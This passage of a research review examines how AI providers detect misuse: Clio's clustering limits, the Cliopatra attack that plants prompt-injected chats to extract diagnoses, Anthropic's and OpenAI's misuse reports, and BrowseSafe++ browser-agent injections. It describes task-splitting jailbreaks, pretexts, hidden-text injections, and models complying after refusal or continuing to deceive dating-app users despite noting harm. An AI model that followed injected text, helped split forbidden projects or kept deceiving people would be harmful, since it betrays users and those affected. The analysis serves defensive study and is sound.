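| Accurate cluster titles (183 clusters) | 99% | 96% |
| Synthetic conversations assigned to the correct topic (38,964 conversations) | 94% | 84% |

For the synthetic test, Tamkin and colleagues chose 20 ordinary topics and 18 harmful ones, and had Claude write conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without knowing the topics, then assigned each cluster to the best-fitting topic. Random guessing would have been right about 5% of the time. Clio scored lower on the harmful data, which they attribute partly to overlapping topics and partly to Claude's tendency to avoid such material.

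Each topic had about 1,000 conversations, so the test shows that Clio can recover common topics, but not that it would detect a topic with only a dozen. The test also provides little evidence about how well Clio identifies tactics. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that these accuracy figures don't apply to questions about a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state. Questions about how users try to manipulate a model would presumably need a separate test too.

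The appendix also warns that cluster descriptions tend to exaggerate harm, partly because Clio's instructions favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Clio can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", for example. If a question assumes that every conversation contains a problem, Claude will find one in each. If an analyst asked which manipulation tactic each user had tried, without allowing "none" as an answer, Claude would name tactics even for users who hadn't tried any.

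Changes in cluster size are unreliable as well, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. A tactic may seem to have doubled since last month only because the new run grouped conversations with it that the earlier run would have put in another cluster. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to learn what each category contains. But fixed categories can count only the tactics that somebody has already thought of.

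### A new technique in 12 chats

Suppose the false-editor story is new and 12 customers have used it. If their conversations form a separate cluster and the minimum size is above 12, Clio discards the cluster. (Anthropic doesn't publish its minimum.) More likely, k-means groups the 12 conversations with the 388 ordinary questions about endings. The model that names the cluster reads 50 of the 400 summaries, including an average of 1.5 from supposed editors. It is instructed not to name a cluster after one or two summaries, so the technique probably wouldn't appear in the output.

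The technique might not reach the clustering stage, because Clio analyses only a sample of the traffic. If the sample contains one conversation in 20, there is a 54% chance that it includes none of the 12. People would have to use the technique about 1,000 times before 50 examples were likely to appear in the sample, and by then someone might have posted it on a forum.

Anthropic's internal safety runs avoid part of this problem. Tamkin and colleagues say that these runs skip the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and that authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. The runs also include some traffic from developers who connect their own software to Claude, but exclude certain accounts, such as trusted organisations with zero data retention. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic promises that employees get no access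 to raw conversations in aggregate research, but this promise does not cover safety investigations.

In a safety run, a cluster of 12 would therefore be kept, but the clustering would first have to produce it. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because they could reveal how much coordinated activity Clio would probably fail to show as a separate cluster. Some new techniques must fall below that level. A larger k would produce more, smaller clusters, but staff would have more descriptions to read and common topics would be split across many clusters.

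Filtering the conversations first, as Anthropic did before the elections, is probably a better solution. If the bookshop selected only conversations in which customers claimed a special role, the 12 supposed editors might be among 60 conversations instead of 400. But someone would first have to think of looking for false roles. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

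### What cluster descriptions can reveal

Dropping small clusters makes sense only if the descriptions would otherwise contain private details. Tamkin and colleagues had a model check 5,000 conversations for such details at different stages of processing. About 10% of the original conversations contained details that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries, and the model found none in the final cluster descriptions. The same checking method was right 98% of the time on 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained invented private details.

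Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, tested a cruder system. He generated 3,000 synthetic conversations and planted secret strings called canaries, such as invented email addresses, in about 60% of them. Any canary that appears in a published description is definitely a leak. When the system described each cluster by quoting typical conversations, canaries leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

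Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations, and used a program to remove text that looked like an email address, a phone number, a postcode or a canary. No canaries leaked, as expected, since the program was designed to recognise them. All 32 remaining clusters contained canaries, so the text removal was probably responsible for most of the improvement. Mehta did not test the two measures separately, and he acknowledges that removing set patterns won't catch a person described in other words.

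The experiment is more useful for showing what a minimum cluster size removes. The number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32 (41%), but the missing clusters held only about 7% of the planted canaries. Since Mehta planted the canaries at random, those clusters probably held about 7% of the conversations too. A minimum can therefore remove a large share of the distinct patterns while hardly reducing the traffic the report covers. The small clusters it removes are the ones an analyst looking for a new attack would most want to see.

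### Planting chats to learn a stranger's diagnosis

Clio doesn't quote users, so CanaryBench's main result doesn't apply to it directly. But its models read text that anyone can write, which makes it vulnerable to prompt injection. *Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used this weakness to extract medical information from a local copy of Clio.

The attacker knows a few facts, such as age, gender and one symptom, about someone who has discussed an illness with the assistant. The attacker plants chats that resemble the target's, so that k-means is likely to put them in the same cluster. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions for the summarising models to include medical history in the cluster's description. The attacker then reads the published description.

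The minimum cluster size can help the attacker. If the minimum is 50, the attacker plants 49 chats, and the cluster appears only if another conversation joins them. The rule is meant to ensure that each description is based on 50 different conversations, but here only one of them comes from a real user.

Annamalai and colleagues had a model write 100 synthetic medical conversations from artificial patient records, since they had ethical reasons not to use real people's. They mixed these with 1,000 random WildChat conversations, then attacked each target in turn in copies of Clio built with four families of models. Without Clio, a strong model that knew the same three facts guessed the disease correctly 22% of the time.

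The table's second column shows how often the planted chats joined the target's cluster. The third shows how often the attacker named the right disease, guessing whenever the attack found nothing. The last two columns describe a cautious attacker who answers only after finding a disease in a matching description.

| Models in the copy | Joined target's cluster | Correct with guessing | Cautious attacker answered | Cautious answers that were correct |
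|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 46% | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 52% | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 43% | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's main claim, that the attack extracts medical history from up to 65% of chats with nearly 100% precision, matches the results for the Qwen version. With Claude, the model Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for, the attack extracted the information in only 17% of cases. The attack also became less effective as other traffic grew. In the Claude version, when the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious method worked on 26% of targets among 1,000 WildChat conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The attacker's answers were still always right, so even 2% is a serious failure for a system meant to protect everyone.

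An attacker might be right less often in real traffic, because among millions of conversations, someone else of the same age and gender could have similar symptoms and join the planted cluster instead of the target. The attacker would then learn a stranger's diagnosis and believe it was the target's.

Clio's final privacy check rejected none of the 163 descriptions from which Annamalai and colleagues' attack had extracted a disease. It gave more than half of them the highest privacy rating, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common information. This may partly reflect a disagreement over what counts as private, since Clio's instructions explicitly mention names, locations and contact details but not illnesses. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Clio's makers promise broader protection, and that the attack can also extract details that are clearly not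 general. In a test with 100 coding conversations, the attack recovered 56 secret access keys, but the users had asked the assistant to keep the key exactly as written, which probably made it easier to extract.

An abusive user might exploit the same weakness by including instructions to describe the conversation as something harmless, so that Clio groups it with harmless ones. Annamalai and colleagues didn't test this, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate interference could let harmful behaviour escape detection.

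### Anthropic's reply and the 2026 audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic before publishing it. Anthropic commented on how feasible the attack would be, acknowledged the general risk, and said it was exploring better filters for sensitive details and tighter limits on access to Clio.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had run a pilot for outside researchers. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. They received cluster descriptions and counts but never saw the conversations. Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster before sharing it, and the company then published the same results.

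The pilot is useful for outside research, but not for research on jailbreaks. Anthropic shared most of the clusters about what users had tried to do in violation of its rules, and withheld those that described how users got around its safeguards. That is reasonable, since publishing a technique could spread it. But outsiders still can't use the data to learn which new methods are in use.

As part of the pilot, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London the clusters it planned to publish, $1,000 in Claude credits, and two weeks to identify a user. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not consider this a breach of privacy, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. A higher minimum would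 also make new techniques harder to see in future studies.

The audit did not test attacks that use planted chats, which Anthropic judged possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. Anthropic announces the sampling period only after a study has ended, so an attacker would not know when to plant chats or what question Clio would be used to answer about them. The chats would also have to reach a random sample and get past automated and human checks. If a study sampled 1% of the traffic, an attacker would need about 4,900 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would still have only a 1% chance of being included.

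Annamalai and colleagues reply that giving outsiders access makes the attack easier, because a researcher, or a friend of one, could know the question and the dates in advance. They accept that the attack might take millions of chats, but say that malicious users already send Claude traffic on that scale, citing Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026.

Anthropic is probably right that the attack would be hard to carry out on its real system. Nobody has shown that system to be vulnerable in practice, and human review is a stronger defence than anything in the local copy. Annamalai and colleagues made a version of the attack that hides the disease in a harmless-looking description, but they did not test whether it would fool a human reviewer. The audit is not evidence against the attack, however, because the Imperial researchers only read finished descriptions and could not add conversations.

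### What differential privacy guarantees, and what it costs

Anthropic's protections depend on models following instructions and reviewers noticing mistakes. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a broadly similar system with a mathematical privacy guarantee. Most of the team works at Google Research. One member, Peter Kairouz, also co-wrote *Cliopatra*, which recommends this approach.

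The guarantee is called differential privacy. Let D be a set of conversations, and let D′ be the same set with one conversation added or removed. A system M, which includes some random noise, is differentially private if for every set S of possible outputs:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the stronger the protection. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so including the supposed editor's conversation could raise the probability of any published result by at most about 11%, plus the tiny amount δ. A reader of the report would learn almost nothing about whether her conversation was in the data. The guarantee holds whatever the other conversations contain, even if an attacker has planted 49 of them.

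Urania clusters the conversations with a method that adds noise, then counts keywords in each cluster. According to *SHIP* (2026), which compares several private methods, Urania also adds noise to these counts before choosing the most frequent keywords. A language model then writes the cluster's description from these keywords.

The noise that hides individuals also hides rare techniques. One textbook method publishes a keyword only if its noisy count reaches a threshold. The threshold must be high enough that a word from only one conversation is published with probability at most δ. With Laplace noise, a common choice, the threshold is 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε. If δ is 0.00001, this is about 12 for ε = 1 and about 109 for ε = 0.1. A keyword found in all 12 false-editor chats would have a slightly better than even chance of being published at ε = 1, and almost no chance at ε = 0.1. A complete system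 must divide ε between the clustering and all the keywords, so it would need higher thresholds for the same overall guarantee.

Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania whose keyword list consisted of diseases, which made it as easy as possible for a diagnosis to leak. Depending on the models, between 15% and 51% of the cautious attacker's answers were correct with ε = 25, and between 58% and 100% with ε = 50. Against Clio, all the attacker's answers were correct. Urania's noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description, so the attacker could no longer trust the result.

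But these settings guarantee almost nothing. For ε = 25, e^ε is about 72 billion, so the formula allows one conversation to change the output almost completely. Annamalai and colleagues chose such large values to compare Urania with Clio's privacy check, and say that values this large would normally be inadequate. The experiment therefore shows that noise can disrupt this particular attack, but it doesn't show that Urania is safe at ε = 25. The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person, so someone who contributes 20 conversations gets weaker protection.

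Liu, Cohen and colleagues say Urania balances privacy with useful results, but Annamalai and colleagues note that the same paper reports a substantial loss of detail, including poorer coverage of topics, even when the privacy guarantee is weak. This loss may be acceptable in a public report about how people use an assistant, where the common topics matter most.

Differential privacy would not work for a safety team, which needs to find the account behind a suspicious conversation, because it hides whether any one conversation was in the data. A provider could use differential privacy for the results it publishes and keep a separate system for investigations, but users would then have to rely on the company's internal rules to limit who reads their conversations.

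## Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report: what account investigations reveal

Clio can point a safety team to a suspicious group of conversations, but people still have to find out who is behind them. Anthropic's threat intelligence team does this by investigating accounts. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and "illicit distillation", in which a rival secretly collects Claude's answers to train its own model.

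The cases show how people hid a forbidden project by spreading it over many sessions, accounts or models, or by giving a legitimate-sounding reason for each request. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, so they don't show how common any method is.

### From a flagged request to a banned account

Anthropic doesn't set out a fixed procedure, but its investigations follow a similar course. Each starts with a lead, such as a request that a classifier blocked, suspicious behaviour that an internal system detected, or a tip from an outsider. All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian Wagner Group, pointed Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform led Anthropic to an account in Kenya.

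Investigators then look at what else the account has done and search for other accounts connected to it. These may share a network address, a login proxy or a template that users repeat almost word for word. In one case, about 70 supposedly independent news websites used the same hosting, which let investigators trace them to a single Claude account. Anthropic can't see what happens to propaganda after it leaves Claude, so staff compare Claude's output with public posts and with information from other companies.

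Finally, staff ban the accounts, judge who was behind them and how certain that is, and use what they learned to improve Anthropic's detectors. They may also inform other companies and governments. Anthropic doesn't say how many investigations find nothing wrong, how many conversations staff read, or how much evidence they need before a ban.

### A grant application on chikungunya

In May 2026, a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research to make chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Mosquitoes spread this virus, which can cause severe pain for weeks or months. Such research can help develop vaccines and treatments, but can also make a virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. This combination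 worried Anthropic enough to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application.

The request led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content of its users' conversations. But its developers also used Claude for their own work through accounts outside that service, and Anthropic seems to have learned much of what it knows about the platform from those accounts. The platform used a competitor's model for sensitive questions that Claude would refuse.

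Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to shut down the networks that had evaded its regional blocks, but the operator was back within days. Claude then wrote much of the code for sending biology questions to more permissive models, which the developers presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit material from the continuing chikungunya research, which now described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function. The classifier that had stopped the openly worded application didn't stop these milder requests.

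It isn't clear that anyone involved intended harm, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they did. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld names partly because it was unsure of the scientists' aims. In The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation". Hiding their location doesn't show whether the scientists meant harm, since any scientist in a blocked country would have to do that to use Claude. Sending refused questions to another model is more suspicious, but a vaccine researcher frustrated by refusals might do the same.

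Some people doubt that companies should make such decisions alone. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News that AI companies have to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

In another case, Anthropic's classifiers blocked a bird flu researcher from using its stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two weaker ones. Anthropic considers this a partial success because the weaker models gave mostly clerical help. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such fields, and that providers should offer their models' most advanced biological capabilities only through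 programmes for trusted users. It describes the changes to its detectors only in general terms.

### Dividing a project into harmless requests

Suppose the bookshop assistant refuses to name the murderer, so a customer opens four accounts and asks one question from each: who had a key to the library, who left dinner early, who inherits the house, and who is left-handed. Each answer reveals little, but together they identify the murderer. The shop would notice only if it connected the accounts.

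Anthropic describes an Iranian operator who used a similar method to build malware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. The operator worked through free accounts in 16 single-user organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. It refused less consistently when the operator broke the project into ordinary web-development tasks and continued them in later, smaller sessions. Anthropic banned the accounts and says it used the findings to improve its safeguards.

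Even a 90% refusal rate gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of 16 attempts would succeed about 81% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a request will probably refuse it again in the same form, but this operator also changed the form of the requests. Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for the divided tasks, which would show how well the method worked.

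A group in northern Yemen used Claude in several sessions to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. It concealed the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group got enough help to continue and test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

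Anthropic recently introduced classifiers for weapons development and powerful explosives. They may catch more of the openly military requests, but a classifier that judges each request separately would probably still have trouble detecting work divided in this way.

### Pretexts that seem normal in each conversation

Other users misrepresented their work. According to Anthropic, a company in Istanbul sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, disguised as a tool for cyber intelligence and countering disinformation. The platform managed about a thousand fake accounts on X and targeted voters by constituency. Claude identified one document as political defamation and refused some requests, but the operator negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability. Anthropic's internal detection found the operator's Claude account, and investigators used details from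 it to map the rest of the operation.

In a case linked to Chinese security services, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on possible unrest, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. Similarly, JailbreakHunter's users found a persona prompt in WildChat that worked when the sender tried it again. In a related case, Claude helped across many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic says it is using both failures to improve its safeguards and train its models.

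The hardest operation to recognise from a conversation was a network of more than 20 dating apps. The Chinese studio behind it told customers that everyone they met was human, but Claude played about three quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 Claude characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people.

The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. No single exchange showed that the customer had been deceived or how the studio made money from the conversation. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but still continued.

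A search for jailbreak wording would probably have found nothing here. The purpose became clear from other evidence, including developer documents about hiding parts of the apps from app-store reviewers. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with Apple, Google and other AI companies. The company doesn't report any change in how Claude responds when it notices such a deception.

### What linked accounts reveal, and how they can mislead

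Related requests can also show attackers testing techniques. In one distillation case, an AI company sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the few successful techniques in a larger campaign. One failed request would hardly deserve attention, but thousands could warn a provider about the next attack, as long as it keeps the failures. Piet and colleagues' active monitoring would discard most of them.

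Links between accounts also show where an operation goes after a ban. Anthropic attributes its largest distillation case to Alibaba and says that after it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind such accounts instead of banning them one by one.

But an investigator who relied on account links alone could blame the wrong people. One account that produced a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some hackers used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so their requests appeared to come from legitimate businesses. Of nine accounts linked to a Russian group developing drone software, eight had done only ordinary freelance work.

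### What changed after the 2025 reports

Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025. The March report described one commercial network that ran influence operations for clients, while the 2026 report contains nine influence cases. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2025), published in August, covered extortion using Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, North Korean employment fraud, and ransomware sold by someone with basic coding skills. The full August report (Anthropic, 2025) also described a bot that wrote messages for romance scammers. Anthropic sees the dating apps as a much larger version of the same kind of misuse.

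In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that had Claude carry out cyberattacks with considerable autonomy. By September 2026, it had found criminals and a lone political activist using Claude in much the same way. The September report added conventional weapons as a category of misuse. It also included evidence of possible biological weapons work, and Anthropic believed no company had previously published such evidence from its own platform.

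Anthropic also reports that influence operations increasingly keep their instructions in files that Claude uses across many sessions. One such file repeated the same mission in hundreds of sessions. A researcher who searched only the users' messages could miss the instructions that controlled the whole operation.

These differences may come from new behaviour, better detection or a different choice of cases. A study with a defined sample gives somewhat better evidence. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to update its classifiers. It had found the accounts through automated safeguards and staff investigations. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the accounts had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware.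 This figure covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it doesn't show how many users do this or how many avoid detection.

### OpenAI's investigations

OpenAI also investigates accounts and compares their requests with material that appears elsewhere. Its report of 8 October 2026 describes two influence operations, one from Russia and one from Iran. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know who employed them. The Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles with about a dozen real news outlets.

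OpenAI learned about the Russian operation partly from internal reports that the operators had written with ChatGPT. It couldn't confirm all the claims in these reports, and some were probably false. The operators had asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* adds that internal reports seemed to exaggerate the campaigns' success through misleading calculations.

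A chat log is good evidence of what someone asked a model to do, but weaker evidence that they did what they described. Anthropic had the same problem with the Malaysian platform. Its dashboard recorded millions of views for one politician, but nobody outside the operation could verify the count.

The two companies found operations with different reach. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign's impact five out of six, the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted, because politicians in several countries had probably commented on the campaign's material. Anthropic also uses a six-level scale, and gives eight influence operations ratings from one to four. But OpenAI didn't disclose how many accounts were involved, and neither company says how many operations it investigated but didn't publish.

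An earlier case shows more clearly how a user responded to a refusal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign, but the user returned to ask for edits to progress reports on it. The refusal evidently didn't end the campaign, and a request to edit a report seems harmless unless an investigator connects it with the refused planning request.

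OpenAI can sometimes use public posts to confirm how ChatGPT's output was used. In one operation from the February report, six X accounts posted comments that a single ChatGPT account had generated, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026). Similar content is weaker evidence when investigators can't trace it to one source. An X account in one Chinese operation posted images that accounts from another operation had already shared, but OpenAI said this was not enough to prove a connection.

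### What outsiders have confirmed

Outside groups have confirmed parts of the background to several of Anthropic's cases. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed the identities of people in the Central African operation and reported that the Wagner Group had created the radio station involved. In July 2026, Microsoft described the same method of attacking hotel guests through Wi-Fi that Anthropic attributes to a group of Russian spies. In 2023, Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, found a brochure for a surveillance product that closely resembles one in Anthropic's report.

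Readers cannot confirm what the users asked Claude or how Claude replied, because Anthropic holds the records. They can see that the Russian outlet Sputnik Africa published a particular post, but they have to trust Anthropic that Claude wrote it. The biology cases are even harder to check, since Anthropic names no scientists, institutions or countries. The trade site AI CERTs notes that some researchers also urged caution about the November 2025 cyberattack case because there was little independent validation.

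Anthropic also has an interest in how readers see these cases. It was planning to sell shares to the public, it competes with some of the companies it accuses, and evidence of serious misuse supports its argument for restricting access to advanced models. This interest makes its admissions of failure more convincing, since a company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would have little reason to reveal that a banned operator returned within days or that Claude complied after first refusing.

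The report cannot include operations that nobody detected. Many of the known operators were careless. The Iranian propagandists, for example, used foreign phone numbers to hide their location but repeatedly told Claude which institutions they worked for. Operators who disclosed less would have been harder to identify, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless ones. Without an estimate of how many operations went undetected, nobody can calculate what share Anthropic finds.

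## BrowseSafe++: prompt injections met by a deployed browser agent

In most of Anthropic's cases, the people who misused Claude wrote the requests themselves. When a model browses the web for someone, the attack can also come from a stranger whose text the model reads. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected such attacks from the traffic of a browser agent, a program that opens and reads web pages and acts on them for its user. The researchers work at Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, and some are also at Purdue or Rutgers University.

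The BrowseSafe++ collection includes attacks in emails and shared documents, which scans of the public web can't reach. It also dates each attack, so it should show how attacks changed over a year, but the evidence of change is weaker than the paper claims because the number of new kinds of attack largely follows the number of attacks collected.

### Attacks the user never wrote

Suppose a customer asks the bookshop assistant what readers think of a new novel. The assistant opens a forum where someone has posted a comment telling any AI agent to send its user's order history to an outside address. The log now contains the customer's ordinary question and a forum page with an attack written by someone the shop has never dealt with. A search of customers' messages would miss the attack, and suspending the customer's account would punish the victim. The shop can find the attack only if it keeps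 and searches the pages its assistant reads.

Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated this kind of attack on Comet in 2025. According to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), Brave's security team hid instructions in white text on a white background and in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's code that browsers don't display. The user asked Comet only to summarise the page, but Comet followed the hidden instructions and, for example, fetched one-time passwords from the user's email. Gavish (2026) adds in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that such an attack may not need any input from the user.

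Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) describe Perplexity's earlier test set in *BrowseSafe*. They modelled its 14,719 pages on those a real agent reads but generated the attacks themselves, so the set could not show what real attackers do. They used 11 types of attack in nine places on a page, and added harmless text that resembles an attack to make detection harder. BrowseSafe++ keeps most of these constructed attacks and adds a much larger number from real traffic.

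### From a million pages to 32,187 pairs

Chen and colleagues started with pages the agent read between September 1, 2025 and September 21, 2026. The agent checks pages with a classifier and 25 text cues, which are search patterns for suspicious wording. The researchers took every page the classifier had flagged, about 603,000, and up to 3,000 a day that matched a cue. This gave 1,152,315 candidates, or 1,092,957 without duplicates.

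Three models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, then each judged twice whether a page contained an instruction that tries to divert an agent from its task. A page needed at least four of the six votes to pass, so one model could not confirm an attack alone, but two could if both voted yes both times. Only 58,036 pages (5.3%) passed.

By this standard, most of the deployed classifier's alarms were false. Even if every confirmed page had come from the classifier rather than the cues, only about one in ten of the pages it flagged would have contained an injection.

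Because the pages contained private information, a model rewrote the text around each injection and replaced real names and details with invented ones. It left the injection unchanged. The researchers then made two versions of every page, one with the injection and one without, and converted both into four views that agents commonly use:

- HTML, the page's code
- Markdown, a simplified text version
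- an accessibility tree, an outline of the page's text, links and buttons
- a screenshot

After several rounds of checks, 32,187 pairs from real traffic remained. Adding 6,488 from BrowseSafe gave a total of 38,675.

These checks may have changed the sample. An injection had to appear in all four views, including the screenshot. If it didn't, the researchers moved it to another part of the page, and after three failures they discarded the pair. This removed about 30% of the pages from real traffic and 5% of those from BrowseSafe. Injections that human readers can't see were probably the most likely to fail. But the published set contains some HTML comments, which a screenshot wouldn't normally show, so it isn't clear how strictly the researchers applied the rule. Either way, the set doesn't reliably show how often attackers hide their text.

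### What the injections tried to do

With the BrowseSafe entries included, the set covers 24 attack types in 18 places on a page. The most common type is role manipulation (25%), which tries to give the agent a new role. Multi-stage chains of instructions (22%) are next, followed by "tool-availability lures" (13%), which presumably tempt the agent to use a particular tool. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions make up 11%.

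Chen and colleagues extended BrowseSafe's list of injection types and report often seeing three of the new types on real websites. Fake policy updates present the attacker's wishes as new rules, fake verification requests present them as a required check, and preference overrides are meant to replace what the user wants. The first two resemble the fake system announcements that WildTeaming found in users' own jailbreaks. Both are common in absolute terms but make up a small share of the set, which contains 788 fake verification requests (2.0%) and 197 fake policy updates (0.5%), compared with 2,191 preference overrides (5.7%).

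About 29% of the injections appear in ordinary paragraphs, 26% in user-posted material such as comments, 22% in shared documents and 9% in emails or other messages. In 43% of cases, the attacker wants the agent to do something its user hasn't authorised. Another 34% try to disrupt the task, and 18% try to steal data. The 18% may greatly overstate how common data theft is in real traffic, because the totals include the constructed attacks. If all 6,488 constructed attacks aimed to steal data, only 399 of the real attacks would have the same aim.

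In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection shares no language with the page, usually because the injection is in English and the page is in another language. For example, 840 pages contain Japanese, but only 85 injections do. Attackers may reuse the same English text everywhere, since most models read English well. This may make the attacks easier to catch. The Decoder reports that detection on the original BrowseSafe set fell to 76% for multilingual attacks because many models relied too much on English trigger words.

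### Did the attacks become more varied?

To measure change, Chen and colleagues counted combinations of type, placement and goal. Role manipulation placed in a forum comment to steal data is one combination, and the same attack in an email is another. They counted each distinct injection once, on the earliest date they saw it, and left out the BrowseSafe entries. The total rose from 481 combinations at the end of 2025 to 614 by September 2026. The last column of the table shows the number of new combinations per injection.

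| Period | Distinct injections | New combinations | New combinations per 1,000 injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 202 | 128 |
| October to December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 | 10 |
| April to June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 | 10 |
| July to September 21, 2026 | 3,761 | 19 | 5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks kept diversifying. They argue that the growth in the running total of combinations doesn't come from collecting more injections, because the number collected went up and down from quarter to quarter. This argument doesn't work, because a running total can never fall, and this one would keep rising for a while even if attackers never changed their methods, since rare combinations take longer to turn up in a sample.

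The number of new combinations also closely followed the number of injections. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, injections rose by 74% and new combinations by 71%. In the third quarter, the number of new combinations per 1,000 injections fell by half. A fairer comparison would use equal-sized samples from each quarter, as with WildTeaming's tactics.

The number of detected injections can rise without any change in attackers' behavior if more people use the agent, if they visit riskier sites, or if Perplexity makes its classifier more sensitive. The paper doesn't report how many pages the agent read in each quarter, so the counts can't show whether injections became more common.

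A new combination is also not necessarily a new technique, since copying an old injection from a forum into a shared document may add one to the count. A new way to persuade an agent may leave the count unchanged if the labelling puts it in an existing type.

The mix of attack types is better evidence of change, because a type's share doesn't automatically grow with the sample. Role manipulation rose from 21.4% of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026, while multi-stage chains fell from 27.7% to 24.2%. One busy attacker or an update to the classifier could still explain part of this shift. If the shift is real, injection detectors will need updates for the same reason as the jailbreak detectors in JailbreaksOverTime. Chen and colleagues note that the dates allow testing a detector on attacks that appeared after a chosen day, but they don't report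 such a test.

### Training on the same page with and without an attack

Web pages are full of harmless instructions, such as "sign in to continue", and a detector has to distinguish these from instructions aimed at an agent. It can easily learn the wrong difference. For example, if most attacked pages in its training data came from forums and most clean pages from news sites, it might learn to recognise forums instead of attacks.

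Pairs prevent this. Suppose two versions of a publisher's page are identical except that one includes a sentence telling agents to recommend only that publisher's books. The detector can't use the topic, layout or harmless instructions to tell the versions apart, because these are the same in both.

Chen and colleagues used the pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, which consists of two small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots. A detector gives each page a score, and a higher score means that an attack is more likely. If f(a) is the score of the attacked page and f(c) the score of the clean one, training tries to minimise

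½ [BCE(f(a), 1) + BCE(f(c), 0)] + λ × ln(1 + e^(m − f(a) + f(c)))

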